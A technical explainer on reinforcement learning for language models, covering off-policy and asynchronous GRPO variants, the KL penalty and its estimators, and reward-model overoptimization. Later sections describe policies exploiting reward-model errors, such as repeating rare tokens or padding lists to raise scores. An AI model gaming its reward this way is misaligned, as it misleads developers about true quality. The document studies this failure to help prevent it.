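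The old answers still held useful information. Without the clip, accuracy at first rose well above that of the clipped runs, sometimes matching training on fresh answers, and then collapsed. On the largest model, the clip had removed 1.22% of tokens when training on old answers and 0.05% when training on fresh ones. It most often removed words such as "First" and "Thus", where the model is uncertain what comes next and the reasoning can take different directions.

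Their alternative, M2PO, limits the batch as a whole. It computes the average of $(\log r_t)^2$ over the tokens that are moving away from the sampling model, and drops the most extreme ones until the average is at most 0.04. A few tokens can then move a long way if the rest stay close. M2PO removed 0.06% of tokens on the largest model. With answers 256 updates old, it came within half a point of GRPO trained on fresh answers for one model and beat it for the other five. The scores come from each run's best checkpoint on the test benchmarks themselves, so they probably overstate the performance of all the methods somewhat.

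The number of updates is an incomplete measure of delay, since ten small updates may change the policy less than one large one. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, varied both the learning rate and the synchronization interval, which is the number of updates between refreshes of the generating model. They trained two Llama models, with one and three billion parameters, on mathematics and got the same pattern for both:

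| Updates between refreshes | Learning rate 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | collapse at 32 | collapse at 64 | stable | stable |
| 16 | collapse at 32 | collapse at 64 | collapse at 160 | stable |
| 32 | collapse at 32 | collapse at 64 | collapse at 160 | collapse at 320 |

Runs were stable when the interval times the learning rate was at most 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ and collapsed when it was 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ or more. The largest stable learning rate is therefore roughly inversely proportional to the interval, though the grid is too coarse to determine the exact relationship. Most settings had a single run, but three runs of the larger model at an interval of 32 gave consistent results.

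Among the runs that collapsed, only the learning rate affected how soon they did. Halving it from 10⁻⁶ delayed collapse from 32 to 64 updates but didn't make training stable. A developer who stopped the run at the lower rate after 50 updates would have seen only improvement. At an interval of 32, training stayed stable for about 1,400 updates at learning rates of 8 × 10⁻⁸ and below. Qwen3-8B took twice as long to collapse as the Llama models at the same unstable rate, so the exact numbers don't carry over between models.

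Huang and colleagues found that the effective sample size collapses shortly before training does, because a few answers with large weights dominate the updates. Their method, VCPO, multiplies the learning rate by the square root of the ratio between the effective sample size and its on-policy value, so the learning rate halves when that ratio falls to a quarter. It also subtracts a baseline from rewards, chosen to minimize noise. With answers up to 10 updates old, a seven-billion-parameter model scored 71.6% on a mathematics test, against 72.0% for synchronous training, and used 92.8 GPU-hours instead of 134.4. Training remained stable at a lag of 128 updates, but the speed gains had already levelled off at 10. Higher-precision arithmetic, which reduces the software mismatch, only delayed collapse in their tests.

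Ritter and colleagues gave up importance ratios altogether. Their method, OAPL, adds a KL penalty for distance from the model that wrote the samples, and turns the resulting problem into a regression:

$$\left(\beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)} - \big(r(x,y) - \hat{V}(x)\big)\right)^2.$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the reward and $\hat{V}(x)$ is a kind of average reward over the answers sampled for the prompt. Suppose $\beta = 1$ and four of eight answers are correct, with a reward of 1 for each correct answer and 0 for each wrong one. Then $\hat{V}$ is 0.62, and the loss is zero when correct answers have become 1.46 times as likely and wrong ones 0.54 times as likely. If the policy goes past these targets, the loss pulls it back, which the clip can't do.

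OAPL beat GRPO on three mathematics competitions while refreshing the generating model only every 50 updates, although GRPO's samples were at most one update old. On code, OAPL trained on answers up to about 400 updates old. It matched DeepCoder, an open model trained with a variant of GRPO, using about 200,000 answers instead of 650,000. The team could not reproduce DeepCoder's published score of 60.6%, so they compared OAPL with the lower score they measured for DeepCoder themselves. The best setting used $\beta = 1$ to compute $\hat{V}$ but 0.001 in the loss. In the example above, this raises the target for a correct answer from 0.38 nats to 380, so the pull towards the sampling model is much weaker than it first appears from the formula.

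### Newer limits on distance from the sampling model

Qi and colleagues attribute the problem with clipping to its use of relative changes. If a token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, the ratio is 100 and PPO clips it, although the probability has risen by only about one percentage point. If another token's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80, the ratio is 0.81, which is inside the band, although the probability has fallen by 19 percentage points. Most tokens in a vocabulary of many thousands are rare, and they include the unusual choices a policy makes when it explores.

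They propose divergence proximal policy optimization (DPPO), which limits the total variation distance, the amount of probability that has moved from some tokens to others:

$$D_{\mathrm{TV}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a \big|\pi(a \mid s) - \mu(a \mid s)\big|.$$

Here $s$ is the text so far and $a$ runs over all possible next tokens. According to *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a token counts if its update would move the policy back towards the sampling model or if the distance is no more than a threshold $\delta$. Otherwise DPPO masks the token, so it contributes nothing to the gradient. Computing the full sum takes a lot of memory, so a simpler version looks only at the sampled token and treats all the others as one. This version limits the absolute change in the sampled token's probability, as *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL*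 (2026) points out, while PPO limits the relative change. With $\delta = 0.1$, DPPO would keep the rare token and mask the common one, the reverse of what PPO does. Qi and colleagues report that DPPO was more stable than GRPO and scored higher on competition mathematics.

GLM-5, an open-weight model trained asynchronously on coding and search tasks, uses a simpler rule. According to *GLM-5* (2026), the system divides the learner's probability for each token by the one recorded at generation, and sets upper and lower limits on this ratio. The single ratio accounts for both delay and software mismatch, and the developers don't need to store old versions of the model. The system discards tokens outside the limits, whatever their advantage. PPO keeps a token with a negative advantage however large its ratio, and a ratio of 10 makes the token's term ten times as large as a ratio of 1 would.

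*Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) treats the two sources of error separately. Its answers are at most two training steps old, and PPO's clip handles the changes due to learning. Another rule, IcePop, masks any token whose probability differs too much between the two programs. Mellum2 is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts, so a tiny rounding difference can change which parts process a token and therefore the token's probability.

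### How fair the on-policy description is

"On-policy" is a fair approximation when samples are only a few updates old, provided the learning rate is low enough and some rule handles the tokens with extreme ratios. Noukhovitch and colleagues measured no loss from a one-step delay, *LlamaRL* reports a negligible effect after correction, and *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* found that a maximum lag of 8 worked best for PipelineRL. The description is wrong for answers that are 256 or 400 updates old, even when the final scores match.

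The evidence on long delays comes almost entirely from mathematics and code, and only part of it carries over to RLHF. The ratios are calculated the same way, and typical chatbot answers are much shorter than chains of mathematical reasoning, so errors have less room to build up. But a reward model becomes less reliable as the policy moves, while an automatic check remains correct. A method that extracts more reward from old samples could therefore improve results in mathematics but speed up overoptimization in RLHF.

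Few direct tests use preference rewards. *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* (Bartoldson, Venkatraman and colleagues, 2025) tested its off-policy method on preference tuning, among other tasks. Noukhovitch and colleagues give the most detailed results. In their experiments, PPO lost much of its advantage well before the delay reached 64 updates. They used a reward model and GPT-4o as judges, so even these results are only indirect evidence of what people would have preferred.

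## How the KL penalty ties the policy to the SFT model

PPO's clip applies to distance from a recent version of the policy, whereas the KL penalty measures distance from a model that stays fixed, usually the SFT model. Instead of learning from the reward model's score $r(x,y)$ alone, the policy learns from

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

The KL coefficient $\beta$ is a price: the policy must gain $\beta$ units of reward to pay for each nat of distance. Averaged over the policy's own samples, the log-ratio is the reverse KL, so training maximizes

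$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The penalty on a single answer can be negative. If the policy is half as likely as the SFT model to write an answer, the log-ratio is −0.69 and the answer's reward increases by 0.69$\beta$. But the expected penalty over the policy's samples is never negative.

### Charges for each token, one score at the end

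The log-ratio for a whole answer is the sum of the log-ratios for its tokens. Training code can therefore charge the penalty token by token, as *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) sets out. Let $s_t$ be the prompt plus the answer so far, and let $\ell_t = \log \pi(y_t \mid s_t) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)$ be the log-ratio for token $t$. For an answer of $T$ tokens, the reward at that token is

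$$r_t = \begin{cases} -\beta\, \ell_t & \text{if } t < T \\ r(x,y) - \beta\, \ell_T & \text{if } t = T. \end{cases}$$

Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and the reward model gives a list of career ideas a score of 1.5. The policy gives the token "course" a probability of 0.60, while the SFT model gives it 0.30, so the KL penalty subtracts 0.069 from the reward at that token. Later, the policy gives "Finally" a probability of 0.20, while the SFT model gives it 0.40, which adds 0.069 to the reward. The penalty applies at each token where the two models differ, while the policy receives the score of 1.5 only at the last token.

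A token also affects the penalties on later tokens, because it changes the text they continue. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) shows that the correct update for a token depends on its own log-ratio plus those of all later tokens. The code can leave out the earlier log-ratios, which the token can't influence, to make the estimate less noisy.

### The best policy under the penalty

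The penalized objective has an exact solution. For each prompt, the best possible policy is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

where $Z(x)$ is the sum of $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ over all answers, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Lambert, in *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, calls it the "reward-tilted reference".

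To prove this, take the logarithm of the formula and solve for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

Substituting this into the objective cancels the reference model:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\!\left[\beta \log \frac{\pi^*}{\pi_{\text{ref}}} + \beta \log Z - \beta \log \frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right] = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

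$Z(x)$ doesn't depend on the policy, so maximizing the objective is the same as minimizing the reverse KL to $\pi^*$. That divergence is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the only optimum. *PoEM* (2026) uses the same identity to measure how far a policy's objective value is below the maximum, which is exactly $\beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$.

Suppose the SFT model has three possible answers to the career prompt. It writes general encouragement with probability 0.70, a list of ideas with probability 0.29 and a list with a plan for each idea with probability 0.01. The reward model scores them 0, 1 and 3. At $\beta = 1$, the formula multiplies the three probabilities by 1, 2.72 and 20.1, which gives 0.70, 0.79 and 0.20. It then divides each result by their sum, 1.69.

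| $\beta$ | Encouragement | List | List with plans | Average reward | KL from SFT model (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.12 | 0.82 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 2.07 | 2.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 4.6 |

Halving $\beta$ from 1 to 0.5 increases the KL sevenfold, and the most common answer changes from the plain list to the list with plans. At $\beta = 1$, a policy that always wrote the list with plans would get 3 − 4.6 = −1.6 after the penalty, which is worse than the SFT model's 0.32. At $\beta = 0.5$ it would get 0.70, which is better than the SFT model but worse than the optimal policy's 0.96.

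At the optimum, all three answers have the same penalized reward, which is 0.52 at $\beta = 1$. The list with plans has a reward of 3, and the penalty subtracts 2.48. Encouragement gains 0.52 from the penalty term because the policy now writes it less often than the SFT model did. Because the penalized rewards are equal, shifting probability from one answer to another can't raise their average.

### What happens to improbable answers

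Dividing the formula for one answer by the formula for another removes $Z$:

$$\frac{\pi^*(a \mid x)}{\pi^*(b \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b \mid x)}\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,a) - r(x,b)}{\beta}\right).$$

A rare answer therefore needs a higher reward to become common, but the extra reward grows only with the logarithm of its rarity. The list with plans is 70 times rarer than encouragement in the SFT model, so it needs a reward 4.2$\beta$ higher to become as likely as encouragement. An answer a thousand times rarer than the list would need only another 6.9$\beta$.

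The penalty discourages answers that are improbable under the SFT model, but it can't rule them out. If the SFT model gives an answer a probability of 1%, the penalty for always writing it is fixed at 4.6$\beta$, so a high enough reward can outweigh it. If the reward model mistakenly scored the list with plans 8 instead of 3, the optimal policy at $\beta = 1$ would write that list 95% of the time.

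No reward can raise an answer's probability above zero if the reference model gives it a probability of exactly zero, because the formula multiplies by the reference probability. Language models give every token some probability, so exact zeros are rare unless the developer cuts off unlikely tokens during sampling. In practice, training may not reach $\pi^*$, its intended endpoint, because the policy can learn only from answers it happens to generate.

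### Adjusting β to reach a target distance

Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same $\beta$ but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different distances from the starting model, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments they therefore chose a target KL and let a controller adjust $\beta$ during training. With $K_t$ for the policy's current KL from the starting model and $K^*$ for the target, the controller computes the relative error $e_t$, keeps it between −0.2 and 0.2, and changes $\beta$ in proportion:

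$$e_t = \min\!\big(0.2,\ \max(-0.2,\ K_t/K^* - 1)\big), \qquad \beta_{t+1} = \beta_t + 0.1\, e_t\, \beta_t.$$

One experiment had a target of 8 nats. At 8.8 nats, the KL divergence is 10% above the target, so $\beta$ rises by 1%. At 12 nats it is 50% above, but the limit reduces the error to 20%, so $\beta$ rises by 2%. At 4 nats the same limit applies, and $\beta$ falls by 2%. Because no step can change $\beta$ by more than 2%, doubling it takes at least 35 steps, and a single noisy measurement does little harm.

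When the developer fixes $\beta$, the rewards determine how far the policy moves from the SFT model. The controller instead adjusts $\beta$ to bring the KL divergence to a target the developer chooses. In the three-answer example, a target of 1 nat corresponds to $\beta \approx 0.67$. If the reward model's scores all doubled, a constant $\beta$ would allow the policy to move much further, whereas the controller would eventually double $\beta$ and leave the optimum unchanged.

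Lambert reports that developers have since gone back to a small constant $\beta$ or, in many recipes with verifiable rewards, dropped the KL term. TRL, a popular training library, has removed its version of the controller.

### Is it Bayesian inference?

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, argue that the penalty changes the kind of problem RLHF solves. Without it, the best policy puts all its probability on the answer with the highest reward, or shares it among answers that tie, which they call distribution collapse. Neither better exploration nor a perfect reward model would prevent this, because expected reward always rises when probability moves from a good answer to a better one. They cite signs of collapse, such as repetitive and less fluent text, in translation, summarization, dialogue and code generation.

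With the penalty, the optimum has the form of Bayes' rule. The SFT model is the prior, $\exp(r/\beta)$ acts as the evidence, and $\pi^*$ is the posterior. In the example at $\beta = 1$, the rewards count as 20 to 1 evidence for the list with plans over encouragement, but the prior odds were 70 to 1 against the list, so encouragement remains more likely. RL is then a form of variational inference, a search among the distributions a model can represent for the one closest to the posterior.

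This view separates the choice of target from the method of reaching it. A developer could sample from $\pi^*$ without any RL by generating answers from the SFT model, keeping every list with plans, 14% of the plain lists and 5% of the encouraging answers, and discarding the rest. The remaining answers, about one in twelve, would follow the $\beta = 1$ distribution exactly. If they were bad, the problem would be the reward or $\beta$, whereas if they were good but the trained policy's answers were not, the problem would be the training.

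Korbak and colleagues conclude that RLHF succeeds because it minimizes a divergence, not because it maximizes reward, citing as evidence that RL without a KL term degenerates, while generative distributional control minimizes a KL divergence without RL and works about as well. But the Bayesian form doesn't prevent collapse by itself. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the penalized optimum gives some probability to every answer the reference model can produce, and concludes that the policy can't collapse. In the example at $\beta = 0.1$, however, the probability of encouragement is only about seven in a trillion. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a more accurate account: maximizing expected reward pushes the policy towards collapse, and the KL term only counteracts this, so the result depends on tuning.

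A more basic objection is that people sometimes want a single best answer. Someone who asks for a translation needs one good translation, not a sample from a varied collection. Korbak and colleagues accept that there is a case for this in translation and summarization, but give two replies. First, a full distribution shows how uncertain the model is, and larger models' uncertainty estimates tend to be accurate. Second, the most likely output is often poor, and methods that use the whole distribution, such as sampling several solutions to a problem and taking the most common result, do better.

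These are good reasons to want varied answers, but they don't favor the SFT model's distribution in particular. A developer who wants ten different career lists could reward the policy for making them different. The reply about uncertainty is also weaker after training, because $\pi^*$ combines the SFT model's probabilities with the reward model's scores, so the 0.12 for the list with plans isn't an estimate of the chance that the list is right. The case for the SFT model's distribution is stronger when the reward model is unreliable, because the prior then contains information that the reward lacks.

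The theory also has gaps. Korbak and colleagues say it offers little help in choosing settings such as $\beta$ and doesn't yet explain why Bai and colleagues (2022) found that reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL during training. The formula for $\pi^*$ explains part of this. If the rewards of the SFT model's answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the optimal policy for any $\beta$ has an average reward exactly $\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$ higher than the SFT model's. But that result compares the endpoints of runs with different values of $\beta$, whereas Bai and colleagues took their measurements during runs. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) questions whether the formal result holds when developers replace the penalty with early stopping or rely on PPO to limit the policy's movement, though it says such limiting results are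 likely to be only suggestive of practice anyway.

### Three ways to estimate the KL

Calculating the KL exactly would require a sum over every possible answer, so training code estimates it from samples. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, a blog post, discusses the estimators that most software now uses. With $\delta = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)/\pi(y \mid x)$, they are

$$k_1 = -\log \delta, \qquad k_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(\log \delta)^2, \qquad k_3 = \delta - 1 - \log \delta.$$

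The first is the plain log-ratio. The second is never negative but has the wrong average. The third adds $\delta - 1$ to the first, which averages zero over the policy's samples and tends to cancel part of the noise. For the optimal policy at $\beta = 1$, the values are:

| Answer | Policy | SFT model | $k_1$ | $k_2$ | $k_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encouragement | 0.41 | 0.70 | −0.52 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
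| List | 0.47 | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| List with plans | 0.12 | 0.01 | 2.48 | 3.06 | 1.56 |
| Average over the policy | | | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.30 |

Both $k_1$ and $k_3$ average to the true value of 0.30, but $k_3$ has half the standard deviation (0.46 against 0.93). A small sample can also give a negative average for $k_1$, although a KL divergence is never negative.

The advantage of $k_3$ disappears when the policy rarely gives an answer that the SFT model gives often. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, warn that the variance of $k_3$ can be infinite. If the policy writes the plain list only once in 10,000 answers while the SFT model writes it 29% of the time, $k_1$ for that list is −8 and $k_3$ is 2,891. Most batches would not contain the list, and a batch that did would give a huge estimate.

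Newer estimators replace some of the sampling with exact sums. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* does this with Rao–Blackwellization, a standard variance-reduction technique. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) sums over the most likely next tokens and samples only from the rest, which keeps both the estimate and its gradient correct on average.

### Penalty in the reward or in the loss

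An accurate estimate of the KL doesn't guarantee a correct update, because training uses the gradient of the KL and not its value. A change in the policy affects the average of an estimator $k$ in two ways. It changes how often each answer comes up, and it changes the value of $k$ for each answer:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[k] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[k\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi(y \mid x)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\nabla_\theta k\big].$$

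PPO normally subtracts the penalty from the reward and treats it as a constant, which produces only the first term. GRPO puts the penalty in the loss and differentiates it, which produces only the second term because automatic differentiation can't backpropagate through the sampling step.

For $k_1$, the second term is the average of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi$, which is always zero. Putting $k_1$ in the reward therefore gives the correct gradient, while putting it in the loss only adds noise and doesn't pull the policy towards the SFT model. For $k_2$ in the loss, the second term is $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi$. Tang and Munos, and Liu and colleagues, both show that this is the correct gradient, even though $k_2$ is a biased estimator of the KL.

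GRPO usually uses $k_3$ in the loss, where the factor multiplying $\nabla_\theta \log \pi$ is $1 - \delta$ instead of $-\log \delta$. Tang and Munos prove that this gives the gradient of the forward KL. This changes the optimal policy to $\pi(y) = \beta\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)/(\lambda - r(y))$, where $\lambda$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the three-answer example at $\beta = 1$, the probabilities become 0.23, 0.14 and 0.62 instead of 0.41, 0.47 and 0.12. With the same rewards and the same $\beta$, the policy writes the rare answer five times as often because the forward KL penalizes it much less for adopting an answer the SFT model hardly ever wrote.

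The two factors are nearly equal while the policy is close to the SFT model, but Liu and colleagues describe how they diverge as the policy moves away from it. When the policy greatly favours an answer, $-\log \delta$ keeps growing but $1 - \delta$ never exceeds 1, so the penalty pulls the policy back less strongly than intended. When the policy has nearly abandoned an answer, $1 - \delta$ becomes a very large negative number. For the list that the policy writes once in 10,000 answers, the correct factor is −8 and the $k_3$ factor is −2,899.

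Putting $k_3$ in the reward is worse still. It penalizes the abandoned list by 2,891$\beta$, which pushes the list's probability even lower, when the list should receive a bonus of 8$\beta$ that would help bring it back.

These results treat the whole answer as one choice. Most software applies the loss to each token separately, and Tang and Munos show that this ignores a token's effect on later ones. If an opening phrase leads to text where the policy and the SFT model disagree strongly, a token-level loss penalizes the disagreement but doesn't make the phrase less likely. Using $k_2$ in the loss is therefore not equivalent to using $k_1$ in the reward when the code computes $k_2$ token by token. The same limitation applies to an option in verl, another training library, which *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) describes as combining the value of $k_3$ with the gradient of $k_2$.

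### What a biased gradient does to training

*A Comedy of Estimators* tested four of the combinations by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on math problems, with $\beta$ between 0.05 and 1. Another experiment trained Qwen models asynchronously, with a high asynchrony setting of 10 and $\beta = 0.005$.

| Penalty | Gradient with on-policy samples | On-policy training | Asynchronous training |
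|---|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ in the reward | correct | stable | stable |
| $k_1$ in the loss | zero on average | often unstable | unstable |
| $k_3$ in the reward | biased | partial or complete collapse at every $\beta$ | unstable |
| $k_3$ in the loss | biased | stable, lower scores | stable, lower scores |

At $\beta = 0.05$, using $k_1$ in the reward instead of $k_3$ in the loss raised Qwen's scores by a relative average of 6% on mathematics and 19% on college science questions, and Llama's by 16% and 4%. Adding the estimator to both the reward and the loss, which restores both terms of the gradient, also beat $k_3$ in the loss. However, these comparisons hold $\beta$ constant but not the distance from the starting model. The two penalties differ in strength at the same $\beta$, and smaller values of $\beta$ gave better scores throughout, so some of the gap may come from a looser constraint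 rather than a correct gradient.

Other experiments suggest that the bias matters mainly when the two models being compared are far apart. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics with a $\beta$ of 0.001, and the correct gradient and $k_3$ in the loss gave about the same reward at each KL. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one that it initially differed from greatly, by minimizing the KL between them. The correct gradient steadily reduced the KL, while $k_3$ in the loss reduced it only a little.

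Liu and colleagues found that $k_1$ in the loss neither helped nor hurt, and their runs with it looked almost the same as runs with no penalty. They used a smaller model and only on-policy samples. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, taking four updates on each batch made the Qwen model collapse at every $\beta$ with this penalty. This may be because minimizing $k_1$ in the loss lowers the log-probability of whatever is in the batch. The effect averages out to zero if the current policy generated the batch. But if an earlier version generated it and the loss has no importance weights, the penalty pushes the policy away from that version.

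The results for $k_3$ in the loss also differ between studies. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) found $k_3$ unstable and $k_2$ stable in diffusion language models, which refine a whole text in several passes instead of writing it token by token. That method computes the ratio $\delta$ for the whole answer, which may explain the difference. If $\log \delta$ is 0.02 for each of 300 tokens, $\delta$ is only about 1.02 for each token but about 400 for the whole answer.

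### The penalty with off-policy samples

All of these estimators assume that the samples come from the current policy. If an older version generated them, the KL term needs importance weights, just as the reward term does. When the penalty is in the reward, PPO applies these weights automatically because it multiplies the whole penalized advantage by the importance ratio. When the penalty is in the loss, the weights must be added explicitly, and Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* that GRPO leaves them out.

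They propose multiplying $k_3$ by the importance ratio $w = \pi/\pi_{\text{old}}$, where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the model that wrote the sample. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the report on an open-weight model, adopts the same correction. It also removes the bias that $k_3$ has with on-policy samples. Because $w$ depends on the policy, differentiating the product gives

$$\nabla_\theta (w\, k_3) = w\,(k_3 + 1 - \delta)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi = w\,(-\log \delta)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi,$$

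which has the correct factor again. This works even when the samples are fresh and $w$ equals 1, since the gradient of $w$ isn't zero. According to *DeepSeek-V3.2*, the uncorrected version put enormous weight on tokens that the policy had made much less likely than the reference model did, and the resulting noise built up over successive updates and degraded the samples. The correction works token by token, so it still omits each token's effect on later ones.

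None of the four combinations in *A Comedy of Estimators* has a correct gradient for whole answers when samples are off-policy. But in the asynchronous experiment, training stayed stable with either $k_1$ in the reward or $k_3$ in the loss, and became unstable without a penalty. This is probably because a policy tied to a fixed model changes less between updates, so samples from its earlier versions stay closer to what it would generate now.

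## What the KL penalty is for, and what happens without it

Ouyang and colleagues tried a range of KL coefficients for InstructGPT. Both 0 and 2 did badly, and values of 0.01 to 0.02 did best. At 2, the policy must gain two points of reward for every nat of divergence from the SFT model, which leaves it little room to improve. The reason for the failure at 0 is less obvious, because the policy can collect more reward without a penalty. Developers credit the penalty with keeping answers where the reward model is accurate, keeping text coherent, preserving variety and protecting abilities that RL doesn't exercise, though it does some of these jobs much better than others.

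### Staying where the reward model is accurate

Most of the comparisons for InstructGPT were between answers from supervised models, with some from PPO models, so a policy that stayed near the SFT model also stayed near most of the labeled answers. The penalty therefore reduces the harm from stale labels by limiting the gap between the answers labelers saw and those the policy now writes.

The KL penalty keeps the policy's answers close to the reward model's training data only if the reference model resembles the models that wrote the answers in that data. If the reward model learned from a public dataset of other models' answers, a policy could stay close to its SFT reference model and still write answers unlike any in the dataset.

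A small coefficient also gives little protection against the reward model's errors on fluent text. For example, the reward model scores the list of thirteen ideas 4 points above a list of five, although most people would prefer the shorter one. Suppose the SFT model writes five ideas half the time and thirteen ideas once in two million answers. Under the optimal policy, the two lists are equally likely at $\beta \approx 0.29$, and the longer list is more likely at any lower value. At 0.02, it would almost completely replace the shorter one. Scores from different reward models aren't directly comparable, but with coefficients this small, much of the protection probably comes from ending the run before the policy reaches its optimum.

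### Coherent text, variety and other abilities

The penalty is far larger for gibberish. Lambert's *Over Optimization* mentions policies that repeat rare tokens because they raise the reward model's score. If the SFT model gives each such token a probability of 1 in 10,000 and the policy gives it a probability near 1, each token adds 9.2 nats to the KL divergence. An answer of 300 such tokens adds about 2,760 nats, which reduces the reward by 55 points at $\beta = 0.02$. Always writing the list of thirteen adds 14.5 nats, which reduces it by 0.29 points.

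*Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (Ma, Pu and colleagues, 2026) compared PPO with and without a KL penalty. The experiment trained a three-billion-parameter Llama model on general instructions, using a learned reward model. Without the penalty, the reward rose at first, then suddenly dropped while the KL rose sharply. With the penalty, training was stable, but the KL and the reward both levelled off early. The paper's own method replaces the penalty with minimal corrections that the reference model makes to each answer, and the policy learns to write the corrected version if it scores higher. With this method, the reward kept rising. The same pattern appeared on programming problems with automatic tests.

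The continued rise on general instructions may be partly overoptimization, because the only measure of quality was the reward model used in training. The collapse is a different failure, because the reward model's score fell. Removing the penalty can therefore let the policy overoptimize a flawed objective or cause training to break down.

At low coefficients, the KL penalty only weakly protects variety, because a policy can drop a common answer and incur only a small penalty. In the three-answer example, a policy that never writes general encouragement, and keeps the other two answers in their old proportions, has a KL divergence of only 1.2 nats from the SFT model. At $\beta = 0.02$, the penalty is 0.024 points of reward.

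The evidence is weakest for the claim that the penalty protects other abilities. After PPO, InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on reading comprehension, commonsense reasoning and translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues greatly reduced these losses by mixing in updates that raise the probability of ordinary pretraining text, and labelers liked the resulting model just as much. Raising the KL coefficient instead lowered the reward a lot and never fully restored the reading-comprehension scores. One likely reason is that the training code measures the KL only on answers to the RL prompts. If few of those prompts ask for a translation from French, the penalty does little to directly constrain how the policy translates.

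### Measuring overoptimization with a stand-in for people

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how true quality changes as a policy moves away from the SFT model. Human judgements at every stage would have cost too much, so they treated a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as the ground truth. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. They then trained "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels and optimized policies against the proxies. This let them compare the proxy score with the gold score at any point during optimization.

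The gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{SFT}})}$, the gain in gold score during RL followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to the measured curves, and this $\beta$ is not the KL coefficient. Setting the derivative to zero gives a peak at $d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, where the gain is $\beta d^*$. The gain falls to zero at $d = e\,d^*$, where the KL is about 7.4 times its value at the peak.

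For example, if $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the gold score peaks at 55 nats with a gain of 1.48 and returns to its starting value at 403 nats. At 10 nats the gain is already 1.17, so a developer who stops there gives up only a fifth of the peak gain. The formula can't be right very close to the SFT model, where its slope is infinite.

Larger proxies had a smaller fitted $\beta$ and about the same $\alpha$, so the gold score peaked at a larger KL and reached a higher value. Training proxies on more comparisons also helped, although those trained on fewer than about 2,000 were hardly better than chance. A policy with six billion parameters gained less from RL than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL.

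Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, both normally distributed. Among answers with a given proxy score, each extra proxy point then brings on average

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

extra gold points. With equal variances, half of every gain is real. The gold score would rise more slowly than the proxy score, but it would never fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers outside the proxy's training data, and give the example of a proxy that has learned that longer answers are better. The list of thirteen ideas is an error of this kind.

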